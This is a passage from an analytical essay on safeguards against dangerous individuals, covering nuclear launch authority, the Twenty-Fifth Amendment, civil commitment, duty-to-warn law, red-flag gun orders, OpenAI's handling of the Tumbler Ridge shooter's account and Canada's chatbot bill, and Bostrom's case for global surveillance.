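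Whether a second person is worth adding depends on how often a valid order would be needed and how much harm blocking one would do. Suppose that the chance of needing one during the term is also 1 in 1,000. Adding a second person then lowers the chance of a deranged launch by 0.00095 and raises the chance of a blocked valid order by about 0.00002. This reduces the expected harm unless blocking the valid order would do more than about 48 times as much harm as carrying out the deranged one. Someone who thinks that the threat of a valid order prevents wars every year would also count the harm done by weakening that threat, even if nobody ever gives the order.

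The factor of 20 also depends on the second official judging independently. If half of all presidents appointed someone who would sign anything, and the other half appointed someone who erred 1 time in 20, the average error rate would be 52.5 per cent. The risk would then fall to about 1 in 1,900, slightly more than half its original level.

Absent officials can also weaken the safeguard. Gronlund suggests returning to the present procedure if the other officials cannot be reached. That protects the ability to retaliate, but if the second official were out of reach 10 per cent of the time, the risk of a deranged launch would be about 1 in 6,900 instead of 1 in 20,000. A president who wanted to avoid a veto could also wait until the others were out of reach. For a first strike, which can usually be delayed an hour, requiring a substitute would be safer. Jonas and McWhorter name the deputy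 defence secretary and the secretary of state as stand-ins.

### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation expert, proposed a safeguard in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1981 that needs no second decision-maker. He suggested putting the launch code in a capsule and implanting it beside a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would follow the president everywhere, carrying a large butcher's knife. To get the code and fire nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

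Fisher wanted the president to see one person die before ordering millions of deaths in the abstract language of military options. When he described the idea to friends in the Pentagon, they were horrified and said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement. "He might never push the button," one said. Fisher argued that a president unwilling to kill one innocent person at close range should not be willing to kill millions from a distance.

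No government has adopted the idea, and it works better as a moral argument than as a safeguard. It would probably stop a drunk or careless leader, and perhaps a decent one who had let himself think of deaths only as numbers. A ruler who believed that God or an enemy had left him no choice might kill the volunteer without hesitating. A sane leader facing a real attack would find the killing hardest, so the proposal might weaken the assurance that weapons will always be used when needed more than it strengthened the assurance that they will never be misused.

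Fisher was right, though, that presidents can be cut off from what the plans mean. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president dealt with the power, reports that presidents were generally horrified when they first saw the plans.

### The case for leaving the president in sole charge

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark opposes new legal limits in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019). She argues that one person can decide faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. If enemies thought Congress might hesitate, they might doubt that the United States would fight, and be tempted to attack or blackmail it. Allies who rely on American protection might build their own nuclear weapons. Jonas and McWhorter, who do want reform, share her concern about secrecy, since a leak about a planned first strike could lead the other side to strike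 sooner.

Betts and Waxman reply that a requirement limited to first use would not slow retaliation. A Russian missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States, but a president who wants to start a nuclear war can normally wait for a telephone call. Delay usually does the least harm in the case reformers fear most, a deranged first strike.

Retaliation may allow more time than the ten-minute deadline suggests. Dumbacher notes that the president does not have to launch on warning, because enough of the force would survive an attack to strike back later. Waiting would risk losing the missiles in their silos but leave time to check whether the warning was false. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair treats both hasty retaliation and an unprovoked first strike as dangers. He thought that warnings and prepared plans could push a sane president into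 launching. A second official in the same briefing would help less there than against a president's private delusion, because both would see the same false radar data.

The effect on the threat of retaliation is also small if the extra people are reliable. In the example with two officials, the chance that a valid order goes through falls from 98 to about 96 per cent, so an attacker's expected punishment, *pc* in the earlier inequality, falls by about 2 per cent. Only an attacker who was already close to indifferent would change course. But deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of that chance, and a government that quarrelled publicly over who could authorise a launch might make the system look much less reliable than it was.

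Whitlark's point about credibility applies more strongly to first use. The United States has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to protect allies from an overwhelming conventional invasion. Whitlark doubts that any president could get congressional approval in the current partisan climate, even with unlimited time. Singh similarly argues that the main problem with limits on first use is that deadlock or dissent would weaken American threats, rather than timing. If they are right, the bill from Markey and Lieu would come close to a promise never to strike first, which many of its supporters would welcome. Requiring consent from the vice president or the defence secretary would weaken the threat much less, because either could give it in a single meeting.

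The line between first use and retaliation is hard to draw. Jonas and McWhorter would let the president alone order a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack that threatens the country's existence, because they count such a response as second use. Markey and Lieu would count it as first use. Under their bill, a strike is retaliation only if the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed that a nuclear strike has taken place. Read literally, that would also forbid a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air, which the Peters bill expressly allows. Under both definitions, a deluded president's own belief that an attack has begun is not enough to make his strike count as retaliation.

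The constitutional objection is that the president is commander in chief. Singh notes that in 1787 the framers changed the draft Constitution to give Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" war, and dropped an older phrase about directing military operations. He infers that Congress may refuse to pay for nuclear weapons, but probably cannot tell a president which existing weapons to use. Others reply that Congress makes the rules for the armed forces and that starting a nuclear war is the clearest case of going to war. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. A president who defied a clear statute would therefore be on weaker legal ground, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on nuclear orders, and judges often refuse to decide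 disputes over war powers.

Singh partly agrees with the reformers. He considers a role for Congress the worst option, but he recommends requiring a second official in the executive branch to consent. A president could also make this change by ordering the Pentagon to adopt it, which would avoid the constitutional question, though a successor could cancel the order.

*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), Duke University's reply to Betts and Waxman, defends sole authority by crediting the existing system with having helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. But the system changed repeatedly in those years, as presidents gave authority to commanders and took it back and engineers added locks, so the present arrangement does not have a seventy-year record. Sole authority also has failures of its own on the "always" side, where a president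 may be unable to order a launch when one is needed. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI later recovered the card from a bin.

### Removing an incapacitated president

Whitlark thinks that the Constitution already provides a remedy for a president who becomes unfit. Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which dates from 1967, lets other officials transfer the president's powers without the president's consent. Cervantes, in *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*, and Common Dreams outline the procedure:

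1. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president can answer in writing that he is able. He then gets his powers back, unless the vice president and the cabinet majority repeat their declaration within four days.
3. If they repeat it, Congress has 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both the House and the Senate agree. Otherwise the president returns.

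The third step is harder than removal by impeachment, which takes only a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The first step matters most for nuclear weapons. According to Gronlund, the vice president already has a nuclear football and a code, which the Pentagon would activate only if he or she took over. In principle, launch authority could therefore pass to the vice president within minutes of the declaration.

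A launch takes minutes, and preparing a declaration of presidential inability under Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment would take longer. The vice president needs the support of eight of the fifteen department heads, and the president can dismiss any supporter who is discovered. Section 4 is therefore suited to illnesses that develop over weeks or months, such as dementia or the depression of Menachem Begin's last year in office, but it offers little protection against a single night of drunkenness or panic.

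The amendment also lets Congress create another body to take the cabinet's place (Truthout's *Raskin Proposes New Health Commission for POTUS Fitness Under 25th Amendment*). The Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin's *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity* criticises Congress for never having done so. On 14 April 2026, a week after Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to create such a body.

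Under H.R. 8275, the *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties of the Office Act*, the commission would have 17 members. The four Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate would each choose two doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. Each party's leaders would also choose four people who had held high office, such as president, defence secretary or surgeon general. These 16 would elect the 17th member, the chair. Current elected officials, federal employees and military personnel could not be members.

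The commission could examine the president only after both chambers passed a concurrent resolution ordering it to do so. Such a resolution does not need the president's signature. The commission would have 72 hours for the examination and another 72 to report, so a finding could arrive six days after the vote. The grounds include physical illness, mental illness, and alcohol or drug use. The president could refuse the examination, but the commission could take the refusal into account.

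The bill has more than 60 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee in May 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties*. Unlike the resolution, the bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

If it passed, the bill would remove one weakness of Section 4, since the president could not dismiss the commission's members. It would not remove the other, because the Constitution requires the vice president's agreement whichever body makes the finding. A vice president who disagreed would only have to explain why in the report, and the president would keep the nuclear codes. But the vice president would then have to defend that choice in public against the published findings of a panel with at least eight doctors.

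## Safeguards that identify a dangerous person and step in

Congress has never created a panel of doctors to judge whether a president is fit for office, but every day doctors, police officers and judges detain private individuals whose illness makes them dangerous, warn intended victims, investigate threats and take away guns. On one view, societies therefore already know how to manage individual insanity and mass violence, and could extend the same methods to someone who might misuse a pathogen or an AI system.

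These safeguards depend on somebody close to the dangerous person, such as a relative, teacher or therapist, noticing a change and telling someone with the power to act. They don't require anyone to watch the whole population. Almost all the evidence about them comes from suicides, murders and shootings, because there have been too few biological or nuclear plots to study.

### Civil commitment

Civil commitment is the detention or compulsory treatment, without a criminal conviction, of a mentally ill person who meets a legal test. In California, a police officer or authorised clinician can take someone to hospital for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person dangerous to themselves or others, or unable to meet basic needs. The hospital can then extend the stay by 14 days, but the patient gets a hearing within four days and can ask a court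 for release. Longer detention because of danger to others requires a court order. In England, two doctors normally have to recommend detention, a specially trained professional usually makes the application, and the patient can appeal to a tribunal.

The US Supreme Court has limited states' power to commit people to psychiatric hospitals. Kenneth Donaldson spent almost 15 years in a Florida hospital although the staff had no evidence that he was dangerous. The court ruled in his case, *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside. Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, it required "clear and convincing" evidence for commitment. This standard is stricter than a balance of probabilities but looser than the criminal standard, which the court thought psychiatrists could rarely meet.

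Involuntary commitment suits two of the four kinds of irrational actor, the deluded and the suicidal. It doesn't apply to a mentally healthy person with a destructive goal, such as a recruit to an apocalyptic sect, because the law requires that the person be mentally ill as well as dangerous.

This kind of safeguard can also fail when officials don't follow it up. In December 2005 a Virginia magistrate found that Seung-Hui Cho, a student at Virginia Tech, was an imminent danger to himself, and ordered him to have outpatient treatment. Nobody made sure he got it. The order also barred him from buying guns under federal law, but Virginia was reporting only people it had committed to hospital, so he passed the background checks. In April 2007, 16 months after the order, he killed 32 people.

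### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists sometimes hear about violent plans in confidence. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

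Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or, by the standards of the profession, should have. Warning the victim or telling the police may be enough. The therapist decides whether to act, usually based on what the patient has said, and the patient gets no hearing beforehand. Anyone who objects has to sue or complain afterwards.

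California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some states adopted a similar duty, while others allow therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it.

The rule requires an identifiable victim, which makes it a poor fit for mass murder. In 2012 James Holmes told a University of Colorado psychiatrist that he thought about killing people, but he named no target. She raised her concerns with the university's threat assessment staff. Holmes was leaving the university, and the staff took no further action. That July he killed 12 people in a cinema. In 2016 Washington State's supreme court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient has not named.

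The same problem arises with pilots, whose passengers are strangers to them. The doctor who recommended hospital treatment for the Germanwings co-pilot did not tell the airline. The French investigators later called for clearer rules on when public safety outweighs medical confidentiality.

The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, William Clark, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would commit more people to protect themselves. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards tested part of this by comparing states that had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 per cent. That would be a surprisingly large effect, given how few killers are in therapy when they kill, and other differences between the states may explain some of it. But no study of similar quality shows that the duty saves lives.

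### Threat assessment teams

Threat assessment is a structured inquiry into whether a particular person is moving towards violence, followed by steps to prevent it. The US Secret Service developed the approach after studying 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or come close to it, between 1949 and 1995. Fewer than a tenth of them had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Investigators therefore learned to look for preparation, such as studying a target's movements or acquiring a weapon, whether or not the person had made a threat.

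The Secret Service and the Department of Education later examined 37 attacks at American schools. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning violence. This is the best support for the view that people around an attacker often have useful information. But because the study included only known attacks, it cannot show how many pupils gave similar signs and never hurt anyone.

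A school team usually includes an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer. They interview the pupil and any witnesses, decide whether the threat was a passing outburst or a serious plan, and arrange help or protection. The team has little power to compel anyone, so it has to ask a head teacher, the police or a court for a suspension, a search or a psychiatric commitment, and the pupil can use whatever appeal exists there.

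Dewey Cornell of the University of Virginia and his colleagues ran a randomised trial of this method in 40 schools, covering 201 pupils who had made threats. In the schools with teams, those pupils had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. The trial shows that teams change how schools treat pupils who make threats, but it was far too small to measure an effect on shootings, which are very rare.

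In 2006 Britain's police and health service set up a joint unit, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, to deal with people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. Its staff reviewed 100 early cases they had judged to be of moderate or high concern. They found psychotic illness in 86 of these people, and local services admitted 57 to hospital. After the unit intervened, the staff rated the concern as low in 80 per cent of cases. They were assessing their own work and had no comparison group, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway. Still, most of these people were seriously ill and needed treatment whether or not they would have attacked anyone.

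### Gun licences and red-flag orders

A licensing system puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In Canada, a person who wants a gun has to pass a safety course, give references and answer questions about violence and mental health. A provincial official called a chief firearms officer can refuse or revoke a licence, and the person affected can ask a judge to review the decision. Police records are also checked against the list of licence holders after the licence is issued, which matters because a person who was stable when they got a licence may later become delusional.

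A red-flag order, also called an extreme risk protection order, is a court order to remove guns from a dangerous person who already has them. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and more than 20 US states now have one. The police, and in many states relatives, present a judge with evidence such as threats, recent violence or suicidal statements. The judge can order the guns removed for a short period before hearing from the owner. The owner can then contest the evidence at a full hearing, usually held within a few weeks. After the hearing, the judge can extend the order, typically for up to a year, and the owner can ask a court to end it sooner.

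Unlike commitment, a red-flag order does not detain the person or require a diagnosis. It can therefore apply to a jealous husband or a sane extremist as well as to a psychotic patient.

The best evidence of benefit is for suicide prevention. Jeffrey Swanson of Duke University and his colleagues examined 762 gun removals in Connecticut between 1999 and 2013 and estimated that every 10 to 20 removals prevented one suicide. In a later study of more than 4,500 people in four states, his team estimated that every 17 to 23 orders prevented one suicide.

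Nobody can observe a prevented suicide, so the researchers inferred the number from deaths that did happen. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 of 1,000 people subject to orders later kill themselves by methods that are fatal in one attempt out of ten. That implies about 100 attempts. If 60 of those people would otherwise have used a gun, which kills nine times in ten, 54 of them would have died instead of 6. The orders saved 48 lives, or one for every 21 orders. If only 30 would have used a gun, the orders saved 24 lives, or one for every 42. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people would have used a gun if they'd had one.

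Studies of whole populations avoid that guess but have their own problems. Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen compared Indiana and Connecticut with weighted combinations of states that had no such law. Gun suicides fell by 7.5 per cent in Indiana over the ten years after its law passed. They fell in Connecticut too, but an increase in suicides by other means offset the fall. A study of San Diego County found that California's law had no significant effect on gun violence there in the law's first years.

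The evidence is much weaker for mass shootings. Garen Wintemute and his colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which judges issued orders after threats or other signs of a planned mass shooting. None of the 21 people is known to have later committed one, but most of them might never have done so even without an order. In a larger study of six states, April Zeoli and her colleagues found that about 10 per cent of 6,787 petitions involved threats to kill at least three people. The police and courts are evidently using the orders to try to prevent such attacks, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many the orders stopped.

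The orders also work only if someone applies for one. In June 2021 a 17-year-old in New York State wrote at school that he wanted to commit a murder-suicide. Police took him to a hospital for a psychiatric evaluation, and the hospital released him. New York already had a red-flag law, but nobody sought an order against him. He later bought a rifle legally, and in May 2022 he killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo. The state then required police and prosecutors to seek an order when they had good reason to think someone was dangerous.

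### What national gun laws achieved

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, and bought back or collected about 650,000 guns. They also required every owner to hold a licence and show a genuine reason for having a gun.

Simon Chapman and his colleagues counted 13 shootings in which at least five victims died in the 18 years up to Australia's 1996 gun law reform, and none in the next 20. In a later paper, they calculated that a gap that long would have a chance of about 1 in 200,000 if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Gun deaths also fell faster after 1996, but so did suicides and homicides without guns, and the researchers did not attribute the whole decline in gun deaths to the law.

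The calculation assumes that mass shootings occur independently. If one attack inspires others, both clusters and long quiet periods become more likely. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out that New Zealand also had no such shooting between 1997 and 2011, although it had not banned the same weapons. But in 2019, a licensed gun owner killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Overall, Australia's reform probably prevented some mass shootings, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

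Australia's system failed in December 2025, when a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had passed the check for a gun licence and had six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son in 2019 and judged that he posed no continuing threat.

A gun policy can be successful despite one such failure in many years, but that would be too many for a policy on engineered pathogens. Besides screening owners, the Australian reform removed a class of weapon from almost everybody, including people no official would have suspected. Its record is therefore partly evidence for restricting the means.

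### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. Attackers in Las Vegas and at Florida State University had also used ChatGPT before they acted, but in this case OpenAI had noticed Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack.

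OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025, and its staff reviewed the conversations. The company banned the account for violating its rules on violent content but did not tell the police. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said the material did not show the "imminent and credible" risk it required for a referral. She went on using ChatGPT through a second account.

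Accounts of how OpenAI made this decision conflict. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the victims' lawsuits, which allege that the safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders overruled it to protect OpenAI's reputation, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and rejects the claim that the people responsible put other concerns ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

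After the shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said officers had been to the attacker's family home several times over concerns about her mental health and had taken her for psychiatric assessment. They had also once seized guns from the home, but returned them after the owner asked for them. Officials had already tried versions of both commitment and gun removal.

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports. That is possible, because evidence that she was thinking about an attack would have been more specific than a general concern about her health, and the police would have had eight months to act on it. A 2023 Canadian law also lets anyone ask a judge for an emergency order to remove a person's guns for up to 30 days. But the police had intervened before without lasting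 effect, and nobody can know whether one more report would have changed the outcome.

Requiring that a risk be "imminent" is a large part of the problem. That standard makes sense for an officer deciding whether to break down a door, but an attacker who prepares for months poses no imminent risk until shortly before the attack. A company that waits for an imminent risk before stepping in will tend to miss patient planners, who are the people best able to carry out a biological attack.

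### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

*Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that under its new rules it would refer the same account to the police. The company said a user could pose a risk without mentioning a target, a method and a time. By April it had also told Canadian officials that it had improved how it detects banned users who return and how it responds to people in distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

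These are still the company's own rules, and a company that adopts a stricter rule after a scandal can relax it when attention fades. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) points out that in June 2025 OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to contact the authorities but did not require it to.

Victims, relatives and witnesses have brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, seven of them in April and the rest in September. British Columbia sued on 21 September for negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the chat logs secret but allowed narrow redactions for material such as operational guidance on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Canadian Press'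 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents.

The lawsuits raise a question much like the one in *Tarasoff*, which was also a California case. OpenAI is not a therapist and has too many users to know each one as a therapist knows a patient. But its staff had read this user's conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. A court could impose a duty on a company whose employees have identified a danger, without requiring the company to discover every dangerous user.

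Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this provision as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. A company that broke the rules could face an administrative penalty of $10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

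The bill would require companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis, according to the Government of Canada (2026). BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026) explains that they would also have to publish a safety plan that covers how they notify law enforcement. The bill would not require them to tell the police about a dangerous user, so a company could apparently comply by publishing a high threshold and sticking to it. However, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would see that threshold before another attack happened.

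MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses on the bill by early December and will consider amendments in the new year. Later regulations will settle much of the detail, including how many users a chatbot must have before the law covers it. DLA Piper expects the provisions may take years to come into force.

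American prosecutors want companies to go further. On 3 December 2026 the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. It asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and for referral of serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the group also criticised OpenAI for having no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. Its other requests include blocking help with illegal guns, keeping a crisis response in place even if the user claims to be role-playing, and publishing and auditing firearm policies. The letters have no legal force, but prosecutors can influence legislators and, in some places, bring cases themselves.

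### Should companies have to report dangerous users?

American banks already have a duty of this kind. A bank that detects a suspicious transaction above a set value must normally report it to the Treasury within 30 days. It may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. A similar rule for AI companies would take the final decision on whether to report away from executives who might worry about publicity. It would also let one agency connect reports about the same person from different companies, which might have helped with an attacker who opened a second account elsewhere.

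The banking system also shows how such a duty can produce too many reports. Financial firms in the United States file more than four million a year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, the typical large bank said the authorities had followed up about 4 per cent of its reports. The lobby wants lighter rules, and investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank, so the figure understates their use. But the incentive to over-report is real. Suppose that a report costs a company $50 and that failing to report a future killer brings a penalty of $5 million. The company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of killing exceeds

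$50 / $5,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Nearly all of those users would be harmless. The economist Előd Takáts compares excessive reporting by banks to crying wolf. He argues that high penalties for failing to report lead banks to send so many reports that the authorities struggle to pick out the important ones. A company that faced no penalty would report too little, since it would have to pay for the reporting while the harm from not reporting would fall on other people. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring a report only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious risk, and by having the regulator audit a sample of the decisions.

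Privacy is the other main objection. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposed using an earlier online safety bill for this purpose. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026), he points out that the bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Those protections followed heavy criticism of an earlier plan for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist thinks a chatbot conversation is more like a private message than a public post, so detecting dangerous users would mean monitoring private exchanges.

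His objection is strongest against a duty to search. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already searched, so a duty to report what its reviewers found would not have required more monitoring. But a company that must report what it finds may decide to look less. If the law then forces it to look, the state is in effect ordering a search of private conversations. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. Some users object to the reviews companies already carry out, and two have sued OpenAI over "strangers" at outside firms reading private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

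A mistaken report can also do lasting damage. American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A person wrongly reported for violence might face armed officers at the door and, under a secrecy rule copied from banking, might never learn why the officers came. By contrast, a gun owner under a red-flag order gets a hearing within weeks. Bruno wants users to have a fair way to challenge decisions, which would mean telling them about a report once the danger had passed.

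Fear of being reported may also drive people away from help. Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts might accept a referral to a doctor, but might say nothing if the conversation could be reported to the police. The 5 per cent estimate for therapists gives some reason to worry, though people may not expect the same confidentiality from a company. Users who want to avoid reports can also switch to open-weight models, which their developers cannot monitor. The most deliberate attackers have the strongest reason to switch, so mandatory reporting would probably work best on people who are impulsive, confused or half hoping that someone will stop them.

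For those people, a crisis service or a joint team of clinicians and police, like Britain's, is often a better first contact than a patrol officer. It could send urgent cases to the police and offer treatment in the rest. But it would need enough staff, and in Canada a federal bill on chatbots cannot supply the clinicians because the provinces run mental health care.

Mandatory reporting is easier to defend when the evidence is more specific than a conversation. Many people write about violence without intending any, but very few customers without a laboratory have an innocent reason to order part of the smallpox genome. Reporting such an order gives investigators a name, an address and a physical item to trace, and exposes far fewer private thoughts than reporting conversations would. The new American policy on DNA screening already requires suppliers to report flagged orders, so governments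 could learn how well such a system works before extending it to chatbot conversations.

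## Surveillance of everyone, world governance and better defences

Reporting rules and threat assessment work only if somebody notices the dangerous person in time, and they always miss some people. A society can survive these misses as long as the worst a missed person can do is commit a massacre. Bostrom argues that if that person could destroy a city or start a pandemic that kills billions, society would need preventive policing, meaning surveillance and interception able to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts. It would also need global governance strong enough to make every country provide that policing.

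### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom reaches this answer by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technological development everywhere would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting materials fails when they are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in his "easy nukes" story. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police catch every attacker afterwards.

He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, and estimates that halving the residual might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future weapon would need to devastate civilisation. Suppose it could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. The chance of that is

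log₁₀ 2 / 5 ≈ 6%.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what thorough preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that continuously uploads video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost $140 per person a year.

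A system that watches everyone has to recognise a crime while someone is still preparing it. Bostrom says whether this is feasible depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether watchers can tell it apart from behaviour nobody wants to ban. Preparations can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Assembling a bomb from glass and metal might look unmistakable but take only an afternoon. Work on a pathogen might take months, giving the police plenty of time, but look like ordinary biology.

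The system must also almost never fail. If it stopped 99 per cent of attempts, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts.

False alarms would also be a burden. If there were one per person per year, officers would have to check about 22 million a day. At ten minutes each, that would occupy about 460,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could afford to employ that many, but each false alarm would mean a stranger looking into somebody's home or workplace.

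Bostrom mentions cruder measures that a frightened government might try, such as locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably accept detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Milder versions would keep suspects away from dangerous equipment, or make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. But these measures require the government to know whom to suspect, a problem that monitoring everyone is meant to avoid.

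### Why policing at home would not be enough

If a single release could kill billions, one country without adequate policing would endanger all the others. Bostrom says this would be true even of a well-run democracy that refused such policing because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some authority would have to be able to overrule it, and in theory a sufficiently dominant superpower could fill that role.

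Governments are a separate danger, because they may have reasons to strike first. Domestic surveillance does not restrain them and could make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. A world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, which would also take them away from any deranged head of state. However, Bostrom suggests that the authority might keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. Somebody would command that arsenal, which would bring back the problem of sole authority.

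He is not optimistic that countries would agree in time. During the Cold War they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arsenals that everyone knew to be dangerous, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament.

### A conditional argument

Bostrom says that the case for surveillance and world governance grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms, or that governments should build the Panopticon now. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody abhors. As first steps, he suggests monitoring scientists in certain laboratories more closely and improving systems for whistleblowers. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often overlook how narrow Bostrom's claim is.

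Bostrom's point about timing makes the condition harder to apply. A surveillance system takes years to build, but there might be only hours or days to respond if a laboratory published a result one week and a blogger explained the next how anyone could kill with it. Bostrom therefore considers building a system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry risks even if nobody intended to switch it on. A government that waits for proof of the danger may act too late, but acting earlier means guessing about technologies that nobody has invented.

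### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

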